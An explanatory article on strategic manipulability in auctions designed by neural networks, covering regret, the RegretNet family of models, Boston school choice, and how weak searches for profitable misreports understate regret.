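# Strategic manipulability of mechanisms discovered by machine learning

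## What does it mean for a mechanism to be manipulable?

A mechanism is a rule that turns participants' reports into an outcome and sometimes payments. In an auction, bidders report what the items are worth to them, and the rule determines who gets what and at which price. In a school assignment system, families rank schools, and the rule assigns seats. Whoever runs the system has to ask participants what they want, because only the participants know. A mechanism is manipulable if a participant who understands the rule can sometimes get a better result by answering falsely than by answering truthfully.

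Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies how such rules can achieve a goal, here usually the highest revenue for a seller, even though everyone answers in their own interest. Economists long derived the rules by hand. Over roughly the last decade, researchers have also trained neural networks to find them, and many of the resulting auctions are only approximately safe from lying. The meaning of "approximately" depends on a few definitions.

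### Definitions

Take an auction with $n$ bidders and $m$ items. Bidder $i$ attaches a value $v_i(S)$ to every bundle $S$ of items. In the simplest case, additive valuations, the value of a bundle is the sum of the values of the items in it. The list of everybody's true values, $v = (v_1, \dots, v_n)$, is the valuation profile, and $v_{-i}$ is the same list with bidder $i$ left out. The seller knows the probability distribution behind the values but not the values themselves. Bidders submit reports $b = (b_1, \dots, b_n)$, an allocation rule $g$ hands out the items, and a payment rule $p$ sets the charges. In the notation of Dütting, Feng and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning*, a bidder's utility is value minus payment:

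$$u_i(v_i, b) = v_i(g_i(b)) - p_i(b)$$

The true value $v_i$ determines how much an outcome is worth to the bidder, while the report $b_i$ only affects which outcome occurs. A misreport is a report that differs from the true value.

A mechanism is individually rational if a truthful participant never ends up worse off than by staying out, so that $u_i(v_i, (v_i, b_{-i})) \ge 0$ whatever the others report. It is strategyproof, or dominant-strategy incentive compatible (DSIC), if truth is each participant's best report whatever the others do:

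$$u_i(v_i, (v_i, b_{-i})) \ \ge\ u_i(v_i, (b_i, b_{-i})) \quad \text{for all } i, v_i, b_i, b_{-i}$$

Bayesian incentive compatibility (BIC) is weaker. It requires only that truth be best on average over the others' values, provided the others are truthful too:

$$\mathbb{E}_{v_{-i}}\big[u_i(v_i, (v_i, v_{-i}))\big] \ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{v_{-i}}\big[u_i(v_i, (b_i, v_{-i}))\big] \quad \text{for all } i, v_i, b_i$$

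Conitzer and Sandholm (2002), in *Complexity of Mechanism Design*, point out that strategyproofness is much more robust than BIC. A bidder in a strategyproof auction needs no beliefs about its rivals and has no reason to lie even if they behave irrationally. Under BIC, a bidder with mistaken beliefs about its rivals may do better by misreporting, or think it will.

Ex post regret measures how badly a mechanism fails to be strategyproof. It is the most that one participant could gain by a misreport at a given valuation profile, with the others' reports held fixed:

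$$\text{rgt}_i(v) = \max_{r}\ \big[\,u_i(v_i, (r, v_{-i})) - u_i(v_i, v)\,\big]$$

Here $r$ stands for any report the participant could submit, and $u_i(v_i, v)$ is its utility when everyone is truthful. "Ex post" means after the fact, as if the bidder had seen everyone else's reports before choosing its own. Regret cannot be negative, because the maximum includes the truthful report.

### Two auctions for one item

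Suppose two bidders value a single item at 0.8 and 0.5. In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays its bid. If both bid truthfully, the high bidder wins, pays its full value of 0.8, and gains nothing. By bidding just above 0.5, it would still win and gain almost 0.3. Its ex post regret is 0.3, the limit this gain approaches but does not reach as the bid falls toward 0.5. The low bidder's regret is 0, since it could win only by paying more than 0.8 for an item it values at 0.5.

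In a second-price auction the highest bid also wins, but the winner pays the second-highest bid. The truthful high bidder now pays 0.5 and earns 0.3. Bidding 0.6 or 0.9 instead would change nothing, and bidding below 0.5 would lose the item. The low bidder could win by bidding above 0.8, but it would pay 0.8 and lose 0.3. Both regrets are therefore 0. The same is true for any pair of values, because a bidder's own bid affects whether it wins but not the price it pays if it wins.

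Experienced bidders in a first-price auction shade their bids, meaning that they bid below their values. With two bidders whose values are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, each bids half their value in equilibrium. Suppose the seller instead asks bidders to report their values, and the highest bidder wins and pays half their report. If the other bidder is truthful, a bidder with value $v$ who reports $r$ wins with probability $r$ and gains $v - r/2$ upon winning. The expected gain, $r(v - r/2)$, is largest at $r = v$, so the new rule is Bayesian incentive compatible (BIC), but it is not strategyproof. If the values are 0.8 and 0.5, the truthful winner pays 0.4 and gains 0.4, but could have won with a report just above 0.5 and paid just over 0.25, so their ex post regret is 0.15.

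The halving trick is an instance of the revelation principle. For any equilibrium of any mechanism, there is another mechanism in which participants report their values, truthful reporting is an equilibrium, and the outcomes are the same. The new mechanism applies each participant's old strategy to the value they report, so lying is equivalent to changing strategy in the old mechanism, which gains nothing in equilibrium. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2007), in its background paper to that year's economics prize, credits the philosopher Allan Gibbard with the first version, in 1973, and several economists with the extension to Bayesian equilibrium. A designer can therefore consider only truthful mechanisms without excluding any outcome that another mechanism could achieve in equilibrium.

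### One item solved, two items open

The economist Roger Myerson used the principle to find the revenue-maximising auction for a single item. Myerson (1981), in *Optimal Auction Design*, gives each bidder a priority level that depends on its value $t_i$ and on the distribution $F_i$, with density $f_i$, from which the value comes:

$$c_i(t_i) = t_i - \frac{1 - F_i(t_i)}{f_i(t_i)}$$

In the standard case, where $c_i$ rises with the value, the item goes to the bidder with the highest priority level, provided that level exceeds the item's value to the seller. The winner pays the lowest report that would still have won. For values spread evenly between 0 and 100, the formula gives $c(t) = 2t - 100$, which is positive only above 50. If the seller has no use for the item, the best auction is therefore a second-price auction with a reserve price of 50. The seller sometimes keeps an item that somebody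 would have paid for, but the reserve raises the price in other cases. With two bidders and values rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the reserve raises expected revenue from 1/3 to 5/12. Myerson also noted that a seller who misjudges the distribution loses revenue but does not give the bidders a reason to lie.

Nothing comparable exists for several items and several bidders. Running Myerson's auction once per item can earn less than the optimum even with a single buyer. Suppose a buyer's values for two items are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Selling each item separately at its best price of 0.5 earns 0.5 on average, selling only the pair at about 0.82 earns about 0.54, and the optimal mechanism, which economists have derived for this case, earns about 0.55. Bundling raises revenue here, but it also gives the buyer more ways to lie, such as overstating one value while understating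 the other. With a second bidder, what the seller can offer one depends on what the other takes.

*Differentiable Economics*, an overview in *Communications of the ACM*, notes that more than four decades after Myerson there is no analytical solution for the optimal auction with two items and two bidders. It also cites a proof that finding the optimal multi-item auction is #P-hard for some kinds of instance (at least as hard as counting the solutions to a hard combinatorial problem). Optimal strategyproof multi-item auctions are generally unknown, and the survey *Automated Mechanism Design* (Curry, Fan and colleagues, 2025) lists one notable exception, Andrew Yao's result for values that can take only two levels. *Bridging the Gap Between Estimated and True Regret* (You, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the case of two items and two bidders was still open in January 2026.

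Conitzer and Sandholm proposed in 2002 that a computer should design a new mechanism for each setting, an approach now known as automated mechanism design. They studied settings without payments and found that the search is NP-complete for deterministic rules, even with two participants. If the rule may use lotteries, the search becomes a linear program, which standard solvers handle well. Auctions can be designed the same way, but the programs grow quickly. With two bidders, three items and only five possible values per item, each bidder has 125 possible reports, which makes 15,625 possible pairs of reports. Dütting and colleagues count about 100,000 variables and 4 million constraints for this auction, and their solver took 69 hours. The resulting mechanism is truthful only on the grid of permitted values, and rounding real bids to that grid makes some lies profitable again.

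The neural network RegretNet found an auction with lower regret for the same setting in just over nine hours. Training pushes the auction's regret towards zero but doesn't guarantee that it reaches zero, so it is important to know how much regret remains.

### Average and worst-case regret

A single figure for the regret of a learned auction is nearly always an average over profiles drawn from the value distribution. Dütting and colleagues define this average as the expected ex post regret and observe that an auction is strategyproof exactly when it is zero for every bidder, leaving aside profiles that have probability zero. When the average is above zero, the average, the maximum regret over all profiles and the regret at one particular profile can differ greatly.

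If lying gains a bidder nothing at 99% of profiles and 0.1 at the remaining 1%, the average regret is $0.01 \times 0.1 = 0.001$. That looks negligible when values run from 0 to 1, but the maximum regret is a hundred times larger. An average of 0.001 implies that at most 1% of profiles have a regret of 0.1 or more, but it doesn't identify those profiles, which may well cluster around one type of bidder.

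Real networks show some of this pattern. *Certifying Strategyproof Auction Networks* (Curry, Goldstein and colleagues, 2020) computed regret exactly at 1,000 random profiles for auctions with two bidders and two items. Average regret was between 0.011 and 0.017, depending on the network and the bidder, but a few profiles had a regret of about 0.1.

Ex post regret overstates the danger in one respect, because it assumes the bidder knows what its rival will bid. The bidder in the first-price example needed to know that its rival would bid 0.5. If it knows only that the rival is truthful and has a value between 0 and 1, its best bid is 0.4, which earns 0.16 on average. If it could see the rival's bid each time, it would earn 0.32 on average. Ex post regret is therefore an upper bound on what an uninformed bidder can expect to gain by misreporting, and a well-informed bidder can gain nearly that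 much.

### Why a small regret matters

Researchers report the revenue a learned auction would earn from truthful bids, so the forecast is wrong if bidders shade their bids below their values. The first-price auction is an extreme case. With two bidders and values spread evenly between 0 and 1, a seller who expected truthful bids would forecast average revenue of 2/3, but the equilibrium average is 1/3. Learned auctions have much smaller regret, but a bidder's best misreport can be far from the truth even when it gains the bidder little. For one bidder and two items, Curry, Goldstein and colleagues plotted truthful bids against the best misreports and found the two often far apart, although no regret in the plot exceeded 0.014. The 2025 survey also warns that when such auctions are deployed, a slight violation may shift bidding by much more than its size suggests.

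An auction's revenue can show that it is manipulable. The best strategyproof auction for that one-bidder setting earns 0.55, and the networks in the 2020 experiments earned between 0.568 and 0.593. Curry and colleagues explain that the networks could beat the optimum only because they were not perfectly strategyproof. A self-interested buyer might therefore never pay the excess.

A person bidding once probably won't hunt for a lie worth a hundredth of an item. But Conitzer and Sandholm pointed out in 2002 that an expert needs to write a manipulating program only once, and any number of agents can then run copies of it, including agents that represent unsophisticated people. The effort of finding the lie deters bidders much less when thousands of them share it.

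If only some participants find the lies that help them, the others are harmed too. The best-documented case is school choice in Boston, which involved no machine learning and no money. Until 2005 the city filled its schools in rounds. In the first round, each school admitted children who had ranked it first, in order of priority (siblings at the school, distance from home, then a lottery number), until its seats ran out. Second choices counted only for the seats left. A child with excellent priority at a popular school could therefore lose the place by ranking that school second. *Changing the Boston School Choice Mechanism* (Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues, January 2006 version) gives a small example in which a student has the highest priority at school *a* but truthfully ranks *c* first and *a* second. She misses out at *c*, finds *a* already full, and ends up at her third choice.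 She would have got into *a* if she had ranked it first.

Some parents understood this. A parents' group in the west of the city advised its members to pick a popular first choice and a "safe" second one, and the school district's own guide told families to "consider choosing less popular schools". At the Lyndon, a sought-after elementary school with 50 places, 151 children ranked it first and only 45 ranked it second. But Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues found that 19% of the 15,135 students in the data had put oversubscribed schools in both of their top two places, which wastes the second choice whatever the family's true preferences are. About 27% of those students, 782 children, got no place at any school on their list. If they had left out the wasted choice, 63 of them would have got a place at a listed school. That number is small, but it covers only the one mistake that researchers can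 identify without knowing what families really wanted.

In July 2005 the Boston School Committee voted unanimously for deferred acceptance, under which schools hold seats only provisionally, so that a child with higher priority can still claim one after a rejection elsewhere. Students can then safely rank schools truthfully. Fairness to families who did not strategize was a critical argument in the decision, and theory supports it. In *Leveling the Playing Field*, Pathak and Sönmez (2008) modelled the old system with sincere and sophisticated students and showed that sincere students in effect lose priority to sophisticated ones. They also showed that each sophisticated student does at least as well in the best equilibrium of the old system as under its replacement. The reform therefore took an advantage away from sophisticated students, and a designer who removes any remaining regret from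 an auction should expect some bidders to object for the same reason.

### Lies that the definition leaves out

Strategyproofness only rules out gains from misreporting by one participant, using one identity, in one run of the mechanism. Regret measures what a single bidder can gain by changing its report while the others keep theirs fixed, so it does not capture collusion. In the second-price auction with values of 0.8 and 0.5, every bidder's regret is zero, but the low bidder can agree to bid 0. The high bidder then wins and pays nothing instead of 0.5, which leaves the two of them 0.5 to share.

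False identities are a separate problem that appears when there are several items. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves auction, which extends the second-price auction to many items, charges each winner the value that its presence takes away from the other bidders, and it is strategyproof. Suppose bidder A wants two items only as a pair, worth 1 to it, and bidder B values each item at 0.4. If both are truthful, A wins. But B can enter under two names, each bidding 1 for a different item, and both names win. If either name dropped out, the other bidders' total reported value would still be 1, so each name pays nothing and B gets items worth 0.8 to it.

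The guarantee also covers only a single auction. A seller who has seen a bid of 0.8 can set a reserve price of 0.79 the next time the same bidder turns up, which cuts the bidder's gain from 0.3 to 0.01. A bidder who expects this has a reason to bid below its true value today, even though doing so wouldn't help if today's auction were the only one.

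## How do neural networks learn auctions, and why can lying still pay?

Researchers who train networks to design auctions try to eliminate ex post regret, the most a bidder could gain by misreporting its values, given the other bids. They mostly leave aside collusion and false identities. Most of this work builds on RegretNet, which Dütting and colleagues first described in 2017 and published in a journal in 2024.

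Some earlier computer searches used linear programs, which became too large at about two bidders and three items. Others searched only within a family of auctions already proven to be strategyproof, which might not include the best auction. RegretNet searches all the rules its networks can express. Most of those rules are manipulable, so training has to steer the search towards the ones where lying gains little. In their 2025 survey, Curry and colleagues call this use of neural networks "differentiable economics" and treat it as one of three strands of automated mechanism design, alongside linear programming and learning theory.

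### From bids to an outcome

RegretNet consists of two networks that take the same bids as input. The allocation network determines who gets which item, and the payment network determines what each bidder pays. Both are stacks of units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it through an S-shaped function. Training changes only the weights, written $w$.

For each item $j$, the allocation network computes a score $s_{ij}$ for every bidder $i$ and one more score for the possibility that nobody gets the item. A function called the softmax turns these $n+1$ scores into probabilities:

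$$z_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k=1}^{n+1} e^{s_{kj}}}$$

If two bidders have scores of 2 and 1 and the "nobody" option has a score of 0, the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. They add up to 1 whatever the scores are, so the network can't give the same item to both bidders.

When bidders want at most one item, the network computes a second set of scores, applies the softmax across the items for each bidder, and uses the smaller of the two resulting probabilities. For bidders who value bundles in more complicated ways, the network needs a separate output for each bidder and bundle. Dütting and colleagues developed that version only for small numbers of items, because ten items make 1,023 bundles.

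The payment network outputs a fraction $\tilde p_i$ between 0 and 1 for each bidder. The charge is this fraction of what the bidder says its expected allocation is worth:

$$p_i = \tilde p_i \sum_{j=1}^{m} z_{ij}\, b_{ij}$$

Suppose a bidder reports values of 0.8 and 0.4 and gets the first item with probability 0.67 and the second with probability 0.25. By its own report, the allocation is worth about 0.64. If the payment fraction is 0.75, the bidder pays about 0.48 and, if the report was truthful, keeps about 0.16. Since the fraction never exceeds 1, a truthful bidder never pays more than its allocation is worth on average. The network's design therefore guarantees individual rationality without training.

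Strategyproofness isn't built in, and the payment formula makes it harder to learn because the charge depends on the bidder's own report, as in a first-price auction. To reproduce a second-price auction with bids of 0.8 and 0.5, the network has to charge the winner 0.5, which is 0.625 of its bid. If the winner lowers its bid to 0.6, the price should still be 0.5, so the fraction has to rise to 0.833. If the network outputs 0.82 instead, it charges 0.492, and the bidder gains 0.008 by lying. The network has to make this adjustment correctly for every bidder, every profile and every possible lie.

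Auctions of a single item can avoid this problem. As long as a winner who raises its bid still wins, the right price is the lowest bid that would have won, and a computer can work that out from the allocation rule alone. *Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation* (2026) trains a version of RegretNet for comparison, then discards the payment network and evaluates only the allocation network. With several items, RegretNet has to learn the payments too.

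### Training against the best lie

RegretNet needs no examples of good auctions. It trains on valuation profiles drawn from the distribution the seller assumes, with bidders' true values as the bids. It is trained to maximise average revenue while keeping each bidder's expected regret at zero.

Regret contains a maximum over all possible misreports, which has no formula for a neural network, so the program searches for it. For each bidder and profile, it starts from some misreport $v_i'$, calculates how the bidder's utility would change if each reported value moved slightly, and moves the report in the direction that raises utility:

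$$v_i' \leftarrow v_i' + \gamma \, \nabla_{v_i'}\, u_i\big(v_i, (v_i', v_{-i})\big)$$

The true value $v_i$ stays fixed throughout. In the experiments of Dütting and colleagues, the search took 25 steps with a step size $\gamma$ of 0.1. The program then changed the network's weights to raise revenue and to make the lies it had just found less profitable. It stored each lie as the starting point for the next search at the same profile. Training used 640,000 profiles in batches of 128, so each pass through the data changed the weights 5,000 times. It ran for up to 80 passes.

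The program weighs revenue against regret by the augmented Lagrangian method, a standard technique for optimisation under constraints. It minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(w) = -\,\text{rev}(w) + \sum_{i} \lambda_i\, \widehat{\text{rgt}}_i(w) + \frac{\rho}{2} \sum_{i} \widehat{\text{rgt}}_i(w)^2$$

Here $\text{rev}$ is the average revenue from truthful bids, and $\widehat{\text{rgt}}_i$ is the average gain the search found for bidder $i$. The multiplier $\lambda_i$ converts regret into units of revenue, and $\rho$ sets the weight of an extra penalty on squared regret. The 2019 version of the paper prints the last term as the square of the summed regrets, but its training gradient is that of the sum of squares shown here. *Optimal-er Auctions through Attention* (Ivanov, Safiulin and colleagues, 2022) also restates the loss with the sum of squares.

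Suppose an auction with two bidders earns 0.88, each bidder has an average regret of 0.002, and both multipliers are 5. Total regret is 0.004, so the linear penalty is $5 \times 0.004 = 0.02$ and the loss is $-0.86$. With $\rho = 1$, the squared term adds only 0.000004. If a change to the weights would remove all the regret but lower revenue to 0.87, the loss would improve to $-0.87$ and training would favour the change. If it would lower revenue to 0.85, the loss would worsen to $-0.85$. At this multiplier, training removes the regret only if revenue falls by less than 0.02.

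The multiplier rises from 5 during training. Once every 100 batches, the program adds $\rho$ times the measured regret to it. With $\rho = 1$ and a regret of 0.002, the multiplier grows by 0.1 per pass through the data. The program also raises $\rho$ every two passes, so the penalty on persistent regret keeps growing. Training mostly increases revenue at first and mostly reduces regret later.

### What RegretNet achieved

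Dütting and colleagues first tested RegretNet on single-bidder auctions for which economists had already derived the optimal design. For two items with values between 0 and 1, its revenue was 0.554, compared with the optimal 0.550. With values between 4 and 16 for one item and between 4 and 7 for the other, its revenue was 9.734, compared with the optimal 9.781. Measured regret was below 0.001 in both cases, and the learned allocation rules closely resembled the optimal ones, with slightly blurred boundaries.

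The more interesting tests had no known optimum. With two bidders, two items and values between 0 and 1, RegretNet earned 0.878, while the best auctions from two strategyproof families earned 0.860 and 0.862. When the two items together could be worth more or less than the sum of their separate values, it earned 2.871 against 2.765 in one setting and 4.270 against 4.209 in another. It also learned auctions with five bidders and ten items in under 13 hours.

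The measured regret in the three two-bidder settings was again below 0.001. Dütting and colleagues thought it highly unlikely that so little regret explained the extra revenue, since a similar regret in the first single-bidder test had accompanied an excess of only 0.004. Later results weaken that argument. Ivanov and colleagues retrained RegretNet on the auction with the optimum of 9.781, and it earned 9.951 with a measured regret of 0.0072. No strategyproof auction can earn the extra 0.17, which is about 24 times the regret. In the other single-bidder auction, their RegretNet earned 0.572 with a regret of 0.0007, an excess about 31 times the regret. At such rates, a total regret of less than 0.001 could produce the lead of 0.016 in the two-bidder auction. Revenue and measured regret alone therefore can't rule out that the lead came from regret, though they don't prove that it did.

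The same figures show why the multiplier has to be large. If it is only 5, training will not remove a unit of regret that adds 24 units of revenue.

### Why some regret remains

One reason lying can still be profitable is that the constraint against it is soft. The loss allows regret wherever the penalty is smaller than the added revenue, and training ends after a fixed number of passes, whether or not regret has reached zero. The problem also has many local optima, so training may end with weights that no small change can improve, even though a better auction exists. In their 2021 overview, Dütting and colleagues accept that the method will generally find only approximately strategyproof auctions. The penalty also applies only to average regret, so large gains from lying at rare profiles add little to it.

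Regret also remains where the search misses the best lie. Gradient search uses only the slope at the current report, which can be uninformative in an auction. In the first-price auction with values of 0.8 and 0.5, the high bidder loses if it reports anything below 0.5, so its utility there is flat at zero. Just above 0.5 its utility jumps to almost 0.3, then falls steadily to zero at 0.8. A search that starts at 0.3 has no slope to follow and stays there. A search that starts at 0.75 with a step size of 0.1 moves to 0.65, 0.55 and then 0.45, where it gets stuck on the flat part. The measured gain from lying is then zero, although the bidder could gain almost 0.3. RegretNet's outputs are smooth, so its utility curves have steep slopes instead of jumps, but a steep slope between two nearly flat stretches causes much the same problem.

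More searching helps find profitable lies. To test a finished auction, Dütting and colleagues ran 2,000 search steps from each of 1,000 random starting points and kept the largest gain from lying. This was impractical during training, where the search had to run again for every batch, so the network learned to resist a much weaker search than the one that tested it. Their paper also proves that regret on the training profiles carries over to new profiles if the sample is large enough, but the theorem defines regret by the true best lies, so it does not cover lies that the search missed.

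These misses are systematic, because training rewards the network for revenue earned where the search is weak. Suppose a single bidder's value for one item is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The best strategyproof auction charges 0.5 and earns 0.25 on average. If the network instead charges 0.55 to anyone who reports more than 0.9, revenue under truthful bidding rises to 0.255. But a bidder with a value of 0.95 could report 0.8 and save 0.05, so the average regret is $0.1 \times 0.05 = 0.005$. At a multiplier of 2, the penalty for this regret is 0.010. This exceeds the 0.005 in extra revenue, so training should remove the surcharge.

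That only works if the search finds the lie. A search that starts above 0.9 is on a flat stretch where every report costs 0.55, and one that starts below 0.5 is on another where the bidder gets nothing. Only a search that starts between 0.5 and 0.9 finds the gain. If the starting points are random and a failed search counts as zero, the program measures 40% of the regret and applies a penalty of 0.004, so the surcharge stays for now. But the multiplier keeps rising while the measured regret is above zero, and it will eventually make the surcharge unprofitable. If every search started at the bidder's true value, the measured regret would be zero and the surcharge would stay for good.

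Dütting and colleagues note that their search for misreports resembles adversarial learning. In the adversarial training of image classifiers, a program looks for small changes to a picture that make the classifier mislabel it, then trains the classifier to label the changed pictures correctly. Both methods have an inner search for the most harmful input and an outer search for weights that withstand it. A classifier can become hard to attack with gradients because the gradients have become uninformative, and still fail against a different attack. The search for misreports shares this weakness.

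The auction version is harder in some respects. Someone attacking a classifier is usually allowed only a tiny change to the picture, while a bidder can report any values, so the program has to search a much larger space. Also, a classifier gets no better at labeling ordinary pictures when the search misses an altered one, but an auction with an overlooked lie can charge truthful bidders more, and that revenue counts in full towards its score.

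### A learned liar, a regret budget and context

A later design, ALGNet, by Rahme and colleagues, replaces the separate search at each profile with a second network, which takes the bidders' true values and outputs misreports. It trains alongside the auction and can apply what it has learned at one profile to similar ones, but training doesn't penalize the auction for rewarding lies that this network never learns to produce. Ivanov and colleagues describe the second network as a potentially faster way to estimate regret. After showing that badly chosen multiplier settings can ruin RegretNet's results, Rahme and colleagues also simplified the loss.

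Ivanov and colleagues went further in changing the loss. The designer sets the acceptable regret in advance as a share of revenue, and the program adjusts a single multiplier to meet that budget, raising it when regret is over budget and lowering it when regret is under. RegretNet has no rule for lowering its multipliers. In the example with a revenue of 0.88 and a total regret of 0.004, regret is about 0.45% of revenue, so under a budget of 0.1% the multiplier would rise. The budget starts loose and tightens during training, because a network under a strict budget from the start can get stuck on an auction with no regret and hardly any revenue.

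"Optimal-er Auctions through Attention" introduced a new network, RegretFormer. RegretNet takes the bids as one list of fixed length, so it works for only one number of bidders and items, and swapping two bidders' positions in the list can change the outcome. RegretFormer uses attention, the mechanism behind large language models, to combine each bid with the other bids for the same item and with the same bidder's bids for other items. Because it applies the same weights to every bid, the order of the bidders doesn't matter, and one network can handle auctions of different sizes.

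Both networks trained under the same budgets, with values between 0 and 1. The table gives revenue, with the average regret per bidder in brackets. The last column shows the better of two strategyproof benchmarks, Myerson's auction run separately for each item or run once for all the items as a bundle.

| Bidders × items | RegretNet, budget 0.1% | RegretFormer, budget 0.1% | RegretNet, budget 0.01% | RegretFormer, budget 0.01% | Better Myerson auction |
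|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1×2 | 0.572 (0.00070) | 0.571 (0.00075) | 0.551 (0.00007) | 0.556 (0.00014) | 0.544 |
| 2×2 | 0.889 (0.00055) | 0.908 (0.00054) | 0.825 (0.00005) | 0.861 (0.00006) | 0.839 |
| 2×3 | 1.317 (0.00102) | 1.416 (0.00089) | 1.249 (0.00007) | 1.327 (0.00011) | 1.278 |
| 2×5 | 2.339 (0.00142) | 2.453 (0.00102) | 2.121 (0.00013) | 2.339 (0.00015) | 2.188 |
| 3×10 | 5.590 (0.00204) | 6.121 (0.00179) | 5.020 (0.00062) | 5.745 (0.00022) | 5.312 |

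RegretFormer earned more than RegretNet in every auction with more than one bidder. The tighter budget greatly reduced both networks' revenue, and under it RegretNet earned less in all four of those settings than the better Myerson auction, which has no regret. Some of that loss must come from training that stopped short of the best auction, since RegretFormer earned more at a similar regret. Ivanov and colleagues acknowledge that a classic mechanism may be the better choice where any violation is highly undesirable.

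How closely the networks kept to their regret budgets also depended on the length of the search for profitable lies. Ivanov and colleagues used 50 search steps during training and 1,000 for validation. With the longer search, regret rose from 0.9 to 3.7 times the strict budget for RegretNet with three bidders and ten items, and from 1.3 to 2.5 times for RegretFormer with one bidder and two items. Most of the other ratios rose less, and a few fell.

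Ivanov and colleagues were also concerned that RegretFormer's extra revenue might come from a weaker search for profitable misreports. The search uses gradients computed through the auction network, so two networks with the same measured regret can differ in true regret. They therefore tested each network with the misreports found for the others. If RegretNet's misreports had gained much more against RegretFormer than RegretFormer's own did, the search on RegretFormer would have been missing profitable lies. In all five settings, RegretFormer's own misreports either gained more than those found for the other networks or fell short by no more than a standard deviation.

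The test did find a problem with an older design, EquivariantNet, which also ignores the order of the bidders but has no attention layers. When Ivanov and colleagues trained one network on ten auction sizes at once, EquivariantNet had the highest average revenue, 2.889 against RegretFormer's 2.703. But when tested with misreports borrowed from the other networks, its regret was about 0.010, against 0.004 for RegretFormer. Its own search had approximated the best lies poorly, and some of its revenue depended on the search missing them. Even borrowed misreports can't prove that a network's regret is low, because they all come from gradient searches, which may miss the same lies.

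CITransNet, which Duan and colleagues published in the same year as RegretFormer, also combines RegretNet with attention. Its main addition is that the network receives information about the bidders and items along with the bids, such as descriptions of an advertiser and the ad space for sale, so one network can treat different kinds of bidder and item differently. It still relies on measured regret to keep bidders truthful. In 2026, You and colleagues re-evaluated RegretNet, ALGNet, RegretFormer and CITransNet and found that the regret reported for several of them was often lower than the actual regret, particularly in auctions with multiple items.

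## How much can a bidder gain when the search for lies is thorough?

The published regret figures for RegretNet, ALGNet, RegretFormer and CITransNet all come from gradient searches for profitable misreports. You et al. compared the four search protocols and found that their strength varies greatly.

| Network | Starting points | Steps from each | Step size |
|---|---|---|---|
| RegretNet | 1,000 | 2,000 | 0.1 |
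| ALGNet | 300 | 300 | 0.001 |
| RegretFormer | 1 | 1,000 | 0.1 |
| CITransNet | 100 | 200 | 0.001 |

RegretNet's test tries up to two million reports for each bidder and profile, while RegretFormer's tries only a thousand. The step size also affects whether a search finds the best lie. Adam, a widely used optimiser, changes each reported value by roughly one step size at a time, however steep the slope, so 200 steps of 0.001 shift a value by about 0.2 at most. If values run from 0 to 1 and the best lie is further away than that, the search ends before reaching it. Steps of 0.1 can cross the whole range in ten moves but can also jump over a narrow band of profitable lies.

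A weak search can underestimate regret but cannot overestimate it, because any gain it finds comes from a lie that a bidder could tell. If two searches give different figures for the same network, the higher one is closer to the true regret.

### Exchanging the tests

You et al. ran the official code for each network and then swapped the test protocols between networks. They used auctions with three bidders, ten items and values drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. They left out CITransNet because its values follow a different distribution. The table gives the regret that each search found.

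| Network tested | RegretNet's search | ALGNet's search | RegretFormer's search |
|---|---|---|---|
| RegretNet | 0.00162 | 0.00040 | 0.00155 |
| ALGNet | 0.00478 | 0.00156 | 0.00389 |
| RegretFormer | 0.01059 | 0.14402 | 0.00517 |

No other search found more regret in RegretNet than its own search did. ALGNet's measured regret tripled when RegretNet's search replaced its own. RegretFormer's measured regret doubled under RegretNet's search and rose 28-fold under ALGNet's.

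No search protocol was the strongest for all three networks. ALGNet's protocol, which takes small steps, missed three quarters of RegretNet's regret and two thirds of ALGNet's own. On RegretFormer, however, it found almost 14 times as much regret as RegretNet's protocol, which uses far more computation. This is probably because RegretFormer's most profitable lies occupy narrow regions, which steps of 0.1 skip over. A computationally intensive protocol that works on one network may therefore fail on another.

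You et al. also measured how much searching is needed to estimate ALGNet's regret. With five bidders and ten items, 300 starts of 100 steps took 3 hours and gave a regret of 0.00015. ALGNet's standard 300 steps gave 0.00261 after 9 hours, and 1,000 steps gave 0.00510 after 31 hours. The largest search, with 1,000 starts of 2,000 steps, gave 0.00524 after 217 hours, far longer than RegretNet took to train on an auction of that size. The three-hour search therefore underestimated regret by a factor of 35.

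Extra steps raised the estimated gain far more than extra starts did. With three bidders and ten items, increasing the steps from 100 to 1,000 raised the estimate from 0.00014 to 0.00463. Increasing the starts from 300 to 1,000, at 2,000 steps each, raised it only from 0.00467 to 0.00478. The small step size would explain this. If 100 steps can move a value by only 0.1, the search can reach the best lie only from a random start that is within 0.1 of it on all ten items, which is true of about one start in ten million. With 1,000 steps, a report can reach any point in the range.

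An estimate that has stopped rising does not prove that the search has found the best lie. RegretNet's protocol is strong enough for the ALGNet estimate to level off, but on RegretFormer its estimate was 0.011 when lies worth 0.144 existed.

### Lying about one item at a time

Trying every possible lie would avoid the problem, but the number of lies grows exponentially with the number of items. If each reported value can take 1,000 levels, there are a million possible reports for two items and $10^{30}$ for ten. You et al. searched exhaustively in auctions with two items, which took 86 hours with five bidders.

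Their cheaper method begins with lies about a single item. For bidder $i$ and item $j$, the program tries every level of the reported value $b_{i,j}$ while the bidder's other reports, $v_{i,-j}$, stay truthful:

$$\text{rgt}_{i,j}(v) = \max_{b_{i,j}} u_i\big(v_i, (b_{i,j}, v_{i,-j}, v_{-i})\big) - u_i(v_i, v)$$

With ten items, this takes 10,000 tries per bidder and profile. A bidder who may lie about everything may also lie about one item only, so the largest single-item gain can't exceed the true regret:

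$$\max_j \ \text{rgt}_{i,j}(v) \ \le\ \text{rgt}_i(v)$$

This lower bound is a quick check on other searches, since any search that reports less is too weak. For ALGNet with three bidders and ten items, You and colleagues computed an average bound of 0.00217 in about five minutes. ALGNet's standard search had reported 0.00156, so it had missed profitable lies that change just one number. A search that passes the check may still be too weak. With five bidders, the standard search reported almost exactly the bound of 0.00249, but the 217-hour search found more than twice as much.

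The bound is loose when the best lie involves several items, so You et al. also add up the single-item gains. This second estimate of regret can be too high because the sum may count the same gain more than once. Suppose a buyer values each of two items at 0.8, and the seller charges 1.0 for the pair but only 0.9 if either reported value is below 0.7. Lying about either item saves 0.1, so the sum is 0.2, but the buyer can save only 0.1 in total.

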